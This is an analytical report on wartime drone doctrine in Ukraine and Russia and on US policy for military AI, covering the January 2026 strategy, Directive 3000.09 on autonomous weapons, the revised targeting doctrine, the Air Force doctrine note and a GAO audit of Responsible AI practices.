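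### Who could check the evidence?

Cleared officers and officials could learn from all this, and some did. Eligible Receiver led directly to the 1998 task force. But most of the military, and everyone outside the military, could not study the exercise. Captain Michael Sare, who had led the NSA team, spent years working with Abernethy and Campbell to get the exercise's records released. Abernethy wanted to use it as a case study, and blamed "politics and agendas" for the delay. More than 20 years later, they had obtained eight documents, some heavily redacted, and an edited video.

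Outside critics had to argue about persistent engagement largely from theory and the few operations that became public. Cleared insiders could see much more, but many of them worked for the organisations whose results were in question. David Butt could correct British bomber crews' claims in 1941 because he worked outside the RAF and had the crews' photographs. Cyber operations rarely leave such clear evidence, whereas drone crews in Ukraine film many of their attacks. Outside critics also could not read the 2022 edition of JP 3-12, so they could not point out its mistakes. Unpublished doctrine on AI targeting presents the same difficulty.

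Some of this secrecy protects ways into target networks that still work, and publishing those would be foolish. The case for secrecy is weaker once the target has closed the access or the operation is decades old. Cyber Command's hunt-forward missions already lead to frequent public releases of the malicious software they find, so outside specialists can examine it. For current operations, the Pentagon could give cleared reviewers from outside Cyber Command the original objectives and the intelligence on what happened afterwards, so that people other than the operators judge whether the operations worked.

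## How has drone doctrine been written in wartime, and what can others copy?

The United States first fired a missile from a Predator drone in a test in February 2001. That October it sent armed Predators into combat over Afghanistan, before it had a settled doctrine for them. It could develop one gradually because its enemies had few ways to fight back. Carter (2026), who headed the British armed forces until 2021, recalls in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* that Western forces used such expensive aircraft mainly against insurgents, in favourable airspace.

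Ukraine and Russia have had to develop their methods while hunting each other's drone crews. Their most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into the target by watching video from its camera.

### How Ukraine learns

In most Ukrainian units, the people who fly drones also modify them. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes units with their own workshops, stocks of parts and informal research teams. Good ideas spread through friends, messaging groups and volunteers. Manufacturers hear directly from the front and can change a design within months, sometimes days. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, is enthusiastic about this system, but outsiders describe it similarly. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, credit a "crew" of soldiers, volunteers, charities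 and drone schools.

The government has built on these habits by awarding units "ePoints" for each verified strike, which they can spend on drones, ground robots and jammers in an online store called Brave1 Market. This lets units choose a new model without waiting for a central purchase, and lets the ministry see which models and units do well. In 2024 Ukraine also created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to expand the best drone units and spread their methods through training.

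The results are uneven. Jack Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), published by the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that officers from the best brigades train the weaker ones, which suggests that informal contacts had left many units behind.

Watling also describes something close to a new doctrine. He watched a few of Ukraine's most successful units and combined their officers' accounts into seven phases, which usually take five to ten days:

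1. Survey the enemy's guns, drone crews and supply routes, after first destroying his reconnaissance drones.
2. Isolate the position by striking its supporting weapons and mining the roads to it.
3. Degrade the defences with drone attacks on individual positions.
4. Fix the defenders in place by keeping FPVs overhead, even without targets.
5. Suppress them with artillery, jamming and guns on ground robots.
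6. Send in infantry with armoured vehicles to clear the position.
7. Consolidate by replacing the assault troops and digging new positions.

Drones carry out much of the first four phases. When the assault begins in the fifth, jamming protects the troops from enemy drones but also disrupts their own, so unguided artillery becomes more important. Commanders also prefer to attack in bad weather because it protects the troops from enemy drones.

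Officers told Watling that units lose about 5 per cent of their force in successful attacks of this kind in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed attacks by other methods. The comparison favours the new method because it sets that method's successes against the failures of others. Watling acknowledges that the figures come from only two commanders.

### Jammers, cables and cameras

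An ordinary FPV relies on radio, so a jammer can cut the pilot off from the drone. Russia also jammed the satellite signals that guided Ukraine's American-made rockets and learned to shoot the rockets down. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, an account of a RUSI study, nearly 70 per cent of these rockets hit their targets in 2022. The share fell to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and was often about 8 per cent in 2025.

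In 2024 Russian units began to use FPVs that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so jammers have no effect on the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that by July 2025 Russian FPVs had made some supply roads so dangerous that Ukraine temporarily closed stretches of a highway near Kramatorsk to civilians. Ukrainian troops hung nets over important roads. Both sides also targeted the pilots, who have to stay still while they fly and can reveal their position even when they use fibre.

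Software called "pixel lock" offers another way around jamming. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone follows the image for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. In August 2025, it did not impress Ukrainian operators. One commander told RUSI that his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It was more useful against air-defence systems, other drones and antennas, which have regular outlines.

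By September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was describing FPVs that use AI to keep flying towards a target after losing the link (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He gave no success rate in the speech, so it is hard to tell how far the technology has overcome the pilots' objections. In April Zagorodnyuk still thought autonomy supplemented human judgement more often than it replaced it.

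Advice on jamming could be useless by the time a US joint publication is fully revised. Such details belong in tactics, techniques and procedures, which a force can change quickly. A manual can still set out the order of Watling's phases, since troops will need to find and isolate a position whatever guides their drones.

### Rubicon and the Russian system

Russia also had inventive volunteers, including a project called Judgement Day, but did not share their experience evenly across its army. On 2 August 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, partly in response to Ukraine's best drone units. The center does much the same job as earlier experimental units, but in combat. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), it helps to write drone doctrine, tests equipment, trains crews from ordinary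 units and fights at the front. Its detachments receive drones straight from the manufacturers and report faults directly to them.

Rubicon's crews mostly attack Ukrainian drone teams and supply vehicles some distance behind the front. They played a key part in Russia's recovery of the Kursk region in early 2025. Later that year they helped Russian troops advance in the Donetsk region by stopping supplies from reaching Ukrainian positions. But even with several detachments in support, Russia could not exploit a deep infiltration near Dobropillia in August.

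The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually has new ideas first, while Russia is good at copying them and testing them across several military districts. Both armies still argue over who should command independent drone units and how far behind the front each kind of unit should operate.

Rapid growth has created problems for Rubicon. It expanded from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026, partly by taking drone crews from ordinary regiments, and lowered its standards to do so. Its former commander and about 600 of its people moved to a rival brigade. Ukraine also took many of the best pilots from its other brigades when it enlarged its elite drone units. In both armies, losing drone crews has weakened some of the units that needed to learn good methods from the expanded organisations.

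### What the strike figures count

Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, including 240,000 on Russian troops, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says*. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones now destroyed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. In Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*, he calls this the first verified battlefield data that a fighting army could use for management decisions. By July 2026 the drones' share was about 90 per cent, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026).

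The 90 per cent figure is a share of targets, so it can't be used to establish the share of casualties caused by drones. The ministry counted about 193,500 Russians killed or seriously wounded by drones from January to mid-July 2026, and ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 by late October. That is about 31,000 a month between the two dates. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff estimated Russia's total losses that month at 68,104. On these figures, drones caused a little under half of the casualties. The true share may be higher, because the ministry's count leaves out the lightly wounded.

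The way the data is collected also favours drones. An FPV films its own attack, while an artillery shell needs a separate drone overhead to record what it hit. Units receive equipment for verified strikes, so they have a reason to submit every success and to prefer targets that earn more points. Video can also show a hit without showing lasting damage. RUSI reports that Ukrainian analysts estimate drones have destroyed about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the rest. A suitably modified tank can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage.

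Failures receive much less attention. Militarnyi estimates that around 10 per cent of strike drones get past Russian air defences and reach their targets. The formula that American airmen used for bombs implies that a commander would need 22 drones for a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives. But the formula assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently, which is not true of drones launched together. Ukraine often sends more than 100 along one route to exhaust the defences, then follows them with cruise missiles or larger drones.

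Weather can change the number of troops that drones hit from one day to the next. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces counted 437 Russians hit, down from 688 the day before. A monthly average would hide this weakness, but an attacker can exploit it by timing attacks for bad weather.

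Russian claims need the same care. Rubicon reported 5.7 times as many strikes in March 2026 as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Rubicon center claims it ramped up kill rate of Ukrainian forces* (2026). But Rubicon also more than tripled in size over roughly the same period, which could account for much of the increase.

### Has the drone changed land war?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in August 2023 that the war in Ukraine looked more like evolution than revolution. His Military Times article, *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), compares losses across wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in 18 months. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 alone, and Britain lost 98 per cent in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people called the tank obsolete. Biddle estimated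 that Ukrainian artillery, with drones finding its targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He argued that the increase was modest because armies under fire adapt by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

The artillery figures are now out of date. Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, but FPV drones now cause many of the casualties that artillery once did. The trend was also less steady than he suggested, because a straight line through the two world wars would reach about six casualties per hundred rounds by 2023 instead of eight.

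Tank losses are hard for either side to use as evidence, because an army that hides its tanks will lose few of them. Ukrainian surveillance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025. In May 2023 it had found 470 on the southern part of the front alone. The drop could mean that drones had driven tanks off the battlefield, or that the Russians were adapting as Biddle would expect. Russia later used more tanks again, but for deliberate attacks instead of routine work.

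Under Zagorodnyuk's stricter test, a revolution occurs when established ways of fighting stop producing the expected results. He thinks this is now true of control of the air. Western armies expect to move freely once their aircraft have beaten the enemy's, but small drones can still fly below the aircraft, find troops as they gather and attack them. Davis (2025) also argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones challenge the old principle of concentrating force.

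Sceptics reply that drones have mostly produced stalemate. Carter compares drones with the tank of 1916, which became decisive only after armies had spent two years testing it and combining it with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Analysts in War on the Rocks draw on a historian's view that medieval cavalry dominated because states could no longer raise disciplined infantry. Drones may likewise look dominant because the armies facing them have become bad at manoeuvre.

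A good test would be whether well-trained troops can take ground repeatedly without ruinous losses. Accounts disagree about what caused Ukraine's progress in 2026. Small Wars Journal attributes a counterattack in the Dnipropetrovsk region that February to local superiority in drones. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes some of Ukraine's recovery to drones but "much more" to combining them better with infantry and artillery. Watling's small sample also supports this second explanation. This evidence supports Biddle's view that skilled armies adapt, but adapting requires a lot of support and reorganisation. Watling estimates that one attacking company may need a whole battalion of supporting units, and an army that accepts this will have to change its organisation considerably.

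### What is safe to copy?

Ukraine's methods suit a front that has moved slowly for years, where crews know the ground and can cover most of the likely approaches. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, which discusses analyst Michael O'Hanlon's lessons from Ukraine and Iran, points out that a defender in a mobile war could not place tens of thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones along every route in advance. Most FPV kills in Ukraine happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's most forward positions, so they could help in close fighting on Taiwan or in Korea, but not against Chinese ships and missiles far out at sea.

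Ukraine also relies on FPVs because it is short of other weapons. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, argues in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025) that this reliance has caused Ukraine serious problems. In a passage quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones buzz on* (2025), he writes that artillery and good anti-tank missiles respond faster than FPVs and stop vehicles more reliably. NATO countries have strong air forces and would waste that advantage if they cut aircraft and bombs to pay for FPVs. Watling adds that NATO is preparing its best troops for a possible campaign in 2028 to retake lost territory, while most of Ukraine's units are wearing down an attacker with whatever they have.

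Ukraine's drone industry may be the hardest part to copy. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025, and its crews can open and alter them. In the United States, contracts often leave manufacturers in control of the software and repair data, so soldiers may not be able to fix their own equipment. An army that bought Ukrainian drones under such contracts would miss much of what makes them effective.

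Dismissing the war as a poor country's improvisation would be the opposite mistake, because both Russia and Ukraine have large arms industries and modern forces, as AEI's *The Future of War* points out. Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, spoke dismissively of Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026. But some of the war's problems have already spread, including the cost of stopping cheap drones, which any country with something to defend faces, whatever its terrain. Iran has used cheap long-range drones against American bases and the infrastructure of US allies. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, shooting them down cost far more than the drones were worth.

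The 1991 Gulf War shows the risk of drawing lessons from a war between other armies. Most European forces played little or no part when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a four-day ground campaign after weeks of bombing. Many of their governments concluded that a small, precise force could replace a large one. Zagorodnyuk argues that this led Western armies to reduce their stocks of weapons and ammunition. The end of the Cold War gave governments another reason to cut, but the war made the cuts look safe. Carter, who admired the methods used in 1991, says that NATO had designed them to fight the Soviet army and that success against Iraq could not show how they would work against an equal enemy. Armies that now cut artillery to buy FPV drones would repeat the mistake in reverse, replacing heavy firepower with large numbers of cheap weapons because they worked in one war.

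### What the United States has adopted

American leaders have adopted the lessons about buying fastest. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a directive that treats small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. It lets colonels and their equivalents buy and test drones, and calls for every squad to have cheap, expendable ones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. Hegseth also wanted units to fight each other with drones in training, which should teach them more than flying against passive targets. US trial units have since worked on some of the methods.

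The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme covers small FPV drones, while a separate Defense Autonomous Warfare Group leads on larger one-way attack drones, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026). This split is sensible because it reduces the risk of copying Ukraine's short-range war too closely, since the larger drones would matter more in the Pacific.

The Army published its main counter-drone manual, ATP 3-01.81, in August 2023, before fibre-optic FPVs were common. The manual makes ordinary units, as well as air-defence specialists, responsible for defending against drones, and combines dispersal and concealment with jamming and shooting. Jamming has since become less dependable, but dispersal and concealment still help against a drone on a cable. Fox News reports that Army leaders now call the counter-drone fight "problem 1A". In September 2026, Caine told an air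 force audience to assume that autonomous systems will hunt American formations and that the enemy will track those formations in real time.

Militaries that buy drones must still decide who should command them and how they fit into a larger battle. In spring 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, complained about the many overlapping offices working on drones and said the Navy needed to "get our house in order". According to DefenseScoop, he thought it was making progress on preparing drone forces but was not sure it had worked out how to use them. Hegseth was meanwhile planning a new command for autonomous warfare. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, including testing, integration and military culture. Crews and commanders will need many exercises to learn how drones, jammers and artillery work together,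 which will take longer than relaxing purchasing rules, since a directive can do that in a day.

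## What does current guidance on military AI tell forces to do?

Most current US guidance on military AI, like Hegseth's drone directive, is about equipment. It tells officials how fast to buy AI systems and who must approve a weapon, but gives commanders much less instruction on how to fight with them. The Pentagon has not published the most important recent text on that subject.

The documents carry very different authority. Policy consists of orders about what forces may do and who has to agree. The highest-ranking policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June. Below it are the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's standing rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Doctrine, such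 as the joint publication on targeting, is only official advice. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) carries less weight than doctrine because it is informational and not directive, and an officer can ignore it without breaking any rule.

| Document | Status | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Presidential order | Yes, except for a classified annex |
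| AI strategy, January 2026 | Order from the secretary of defense | Yes, except for classified annexes |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | Standing policy | Yes |
| Joint targeting publication, April 2026 | Doctrine | No |
| Responsible AI tenets, May 2021 | Memorandum that projects should follow | Yes |
| Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, April 2025 | Information | Yes |

### The January 2026 strategy

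Hegseth's strategy tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven projects to show how. Three of them concern combat:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks of several steps, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

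The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant, which deals with deterrence. The last two are for everyday work. Enterprise Agents automates office procedures, and GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. Each project had six months to demonstrate something to a user.

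More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months of its launch, according to a Pentagon statement relayed by Fudan University. That is over 40 per cent of the staff, but the number of users does not measure whether their work improved.

The strategy also requires arrangements with AI companies that let the Pentagon field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which is now a main criterion for choosing suppliers. According to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wants the Pentagon to match the speed of private AI companies. The 30-day rule makes sense because AI models improve so fast that a force using last year's model may be far behind.

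Thirty days is a short time for testing, however. A commander who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one case in a thousand needs about 3,000 independent trials without a serious error, or 100 a day for 30 days. This figure comes from the formula that American airmen used for bombs, with errors in place of hits. Testers can easily manage this if a computer can mark the answers, but not if an expert has to judge each one or a trial needs aircraft and an opposing force. The next model may fail in different ways, so testers have to repeat most of the work. This matters little for software that drafts letters, but the strategy sets the same deadline for models at every level of command, whatever their use.

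Hegseth ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the federal law that requires realistic testing of major weapon programmes before full production. But most of the Pentagon's own rules on AI, including Directive 3000.09, are not statutes, and the strategy lists no exceptions to the board's waiver power. The directive has its own waiver procedure, which would be the more natural way to seek a waiver for a weapon.

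The best-known sentence in the strategy is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and if Hegseth meant that, he is telling the armed forces to accept systems that may not do so reliably. But he may have meant only agreement between offices, because when he repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX, he had just complained about staff work and committees that take months or years. Under either reading, the strategy treats delay as the greater risk without explaining how to weigh the two risks in a particular case, and the right answer for a logistics program may be wrong for a weapon.

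Only a few of the orders deal with how forces fight. Each service chief and regional commander had 30 days to appoint an AI Integration Lead, who must develop warfighting concepts and experiments together with the technology. A senior Joint Staff official reports to Hegseth on this every quarter. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, has to set criteria for good experiments, and those criteria could be among the most useful products of the strategy.

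Another order tells Pentagon budget officials to review the funding of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. Commanders who fear for their budgets may then leave out the units without AI that a fair comparison needs. The strategy also makes future funding depend mainly on measures of how much people use each AI system and how it affects the mission. Usage is far easier to measure than effects on the mission, so it could easily determine which systems keep their funding.

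Finally, suppliers can no longer set limits on how the military uses their AI. The strategy calls for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. In February the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The White House went further in June, ordering agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. A military has a reasonable case for this, since no commander wants a supplier to switch off a system during a war. But it makes the Pentagon's own rules much more important, because little besides those rules and the law can then prevent a use that a supplier objects to.

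### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. People often describe it as a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is an approval process. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains its three categories, which depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
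- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator.

A weapon's category of autonomy depends on procedure as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has advertised it as supervised by an operator. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. A commander could change such a drone's category by changing an instruction, without altering the machine.

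All these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. This flexibility is sensible up to a point, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea needs less human attention than a drone over a town. But it also means that two officers can read the rule in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

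The approval process is much more specific. Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering. The same officials approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, whether the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. Lawyers review it at both stages. Testers have to recheck the software after later changes, which could be difficult if there is a new AI model every few months.

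Weapons exempt from this senior review include all semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks without targeting people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and has found no reports of one in US service. But the directive would permit such a weapon if the three officials approved it, and the Pentagon has not said publicly that it has none.

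#### Where the definitions run out

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw for a drone swarm. Suppose that reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a swarm to attack it 20 minutes later. Because a person selected this specific group of tanks, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. An article in Just Security raises the question of whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the original group.

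A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the group of tanks a commander selected could by then be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that searches all of it will attack whatever its software recognises as a tank, so the commander's decision could extend to tanks that no person had seen. The directive gives examples such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, but doesn't limit how long or over what distance the selection stays valid. Adding a time limit and a boundary on the map could fix much of this.

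The directive also covers weapons but not the software that advises the people who fire them. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a human, who decides. If it recommends 50 targets and a human approves each one, no autonomous weapon is involved, even if the human spends only ten seconds on each. This is a serious gap, because much of the AI that commanders already use gives advice. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack fit the categories even less well than decision-support systems do.

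#### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the new version every year. The aim is the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order does not specify which definitions should change or whether approval should become easier. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, and this definition could support strict or loose rules.

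The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not seem to have announced a new version. It may have missed the deadline or finished the work without publishing it. A yearly review would be a large change for a document that was not rewritten until more than ten years after its first edition, but it seems reasonable for a technology that changes this fast.

The order also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with the guidance attached to it. That guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing people from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. The order gave two other government bodies 90 days to write a new policy on how national security agencies govern their AI, and gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing their AI.

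Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information and set few limits. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must tell the armed services committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The following year's act requires the Pentagon to report regularly on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or fielded. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have barred federal money for any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass as a separate law. Neither act defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. The president can therefore change most of the rules by memorandum, as he did in June.

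### The targeting doctrine nobody outside can read

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June from internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under current procedure, a human operator initiates every action. The new edition describes systems in which AI could initiate some steps while a person supervises.

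A great deal depends on which steps. The 2018 edition, which is public, sets out a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives.
2. Staff identify and rank targets.
3. They work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect.
4. The commander approves the plan and assigns forces.
5. Those forces plan and carry out the attack.
6. Analysts assess the result.

In the second phase, AI that initiates a step might open a file on a vehicle it has just detected in a satellite image, and a mistake would waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. AI that initiates the attack in the fifth phase would be part of an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would apply. Doctrine cannot override that policy, so a commander who wanted such a system would still need one that had passed the senior review or was exempt from it.

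Press accounts differ on whether the change has taken effect. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's website, says that it has and that commanders now monitor strikes that AI initiates. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state outlet, describes a possible future transition. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's opponents may require fully autonomous systems. Amoussou also describes the change as something the doctrine envisages, and quotes a Pentagon official who said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The second reading is more likely, since it fits the official's statement and the contrast with present procedure.

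If so, the passage would fit in a "futures chapter", the part of a joint publication that can describe developments experience cannot yet support. These accounts don't show where the passage appears, and nobody outside can establish this without the text. The timing is a small reason to doubt that it is in a futures chapter. A full revision nominally takes 300 days, so writers working to that schedule would have started in June or July 2025. The instruction and manual that allow futures chapters appeared that November, although the writers could have added one before the text went for signature. A Joint Staff spokesman told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of study.

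Staff would read the passage as advice on what to prepare for if it were in a futures chapter, but in the main text they could easily read it as advice on what to do now. The publication is supposed to rest on existing capabilities, and staff already have AI tools on their desks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses Maven, a system that puts intelligence on a digital map and that US forces have used in combat. It also reports that a Pentagon memo would give Maven stable long-term funding.

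How closely a person can supervise an AI also depends on how fast it acts. If AI initiates 40 actions an hour, one supervisor has 90 seconds for each. At 400 an hour, the supervisor has nine seconds, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to look at an image and consider whether the building next door is a school. A useful manual would specify how many actions one person may supervise and what a commander should do when the number gets too high. The published accounts don't indicate whether the new edition does this.

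### What the Air Force tells its people

The Air Force's doctrine note of April 2025 is the closest thing to a public US teaching text on working with AI. Its model is human-machine teaming, in which AI handles large amounts of data quickly while people supply judgement and context and remain responsible for the result. The note's official page also offers a podcast in which AI discusses it.

The note's most practical advice is to match human supervision to the harm an error could do, with close supervision where a mistake could kill someone and less where it would only waste time. This is better than requiring a human to check everything, because staff who check every routine output will have little attention left for the dangerous ones.

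A short calculation shows how the rule works and where it needs help. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *T* the cost of the check, including any delay. A check is worth making if

p × c × L > T

Suppose the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a reviewer catches half of its errors, and a check takes five minutes. The check is then worth the time if an error would waste more than 500 minutes, or about eight hours of work. That would justify checking almost any decision to attack, but not most routine summaries.

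The reviewer's skill matters as much as the size of the loss. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If it reduces the share of errors the reviewer catches from half to one in ten, the same five-minute check removes only a fifth as much risk. A staff that followed the rule mechanically would assign a person to every dangerous system and wrongly assume that this removed the danger. Checking also takes time, and when a missile is a few seconds from a ship, it could hit before a careful check is finished, which is why Directive 3000.09 treats defensive systems more leniently. In such cases people have to use their judgement beforehand, when deciding where and against what the system may fire.

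The note ends with unanswered questions, which is unusual for a doctrine text and to its credit. One is about the loss of human experience. People learn to judge by doing the work, and AI may take over the work that taught them. For example, an image analyst might learn to recognise a decoy after looking at thousands of real vehicles. If software does that job for ten years, the service may have no analysts left who could tell when the software is wrong. This matters because the supervision rule relies on such people.

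Outside advice has tended to focus on how to organise the work. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the CDAO study the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop AI tools together, and spread its methods to other headquarters. It also recommends data and evaluation teams at the regional commands. Those teams could be valuable because when a headquarters builds its own tools, someone other than the builders should check them.

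### Are projects following the guidelines?

The Pentagon's approach to safe and lawful AI, which it calls Responsible AI, began with five ethical principles in February 2020. A May 2021 memorandum added six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing, requirements and training. The following year the Pentagon divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to different organisations. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, examines how that work has gone.

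GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software to recognise targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
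- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports this more precisely as no requirements that matched them.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding.

The number of teams that had identified risks is less troubling than it looks, because the guidelines ask teams to identify them. It might be more useful to know why the other four teams had not. The answers on requirements and monitoring are worse, because requirements determine what a contractor builds, and a system that worked well in tests can fail later when the enemy or the data changes. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still correct these problems.

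The survey is good evidence that some projects depart from the guidelines, but its ten cases cannot show how common that is. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of them, and GAO did not choose the organisations at random. Even in a random sample of ten, four such answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

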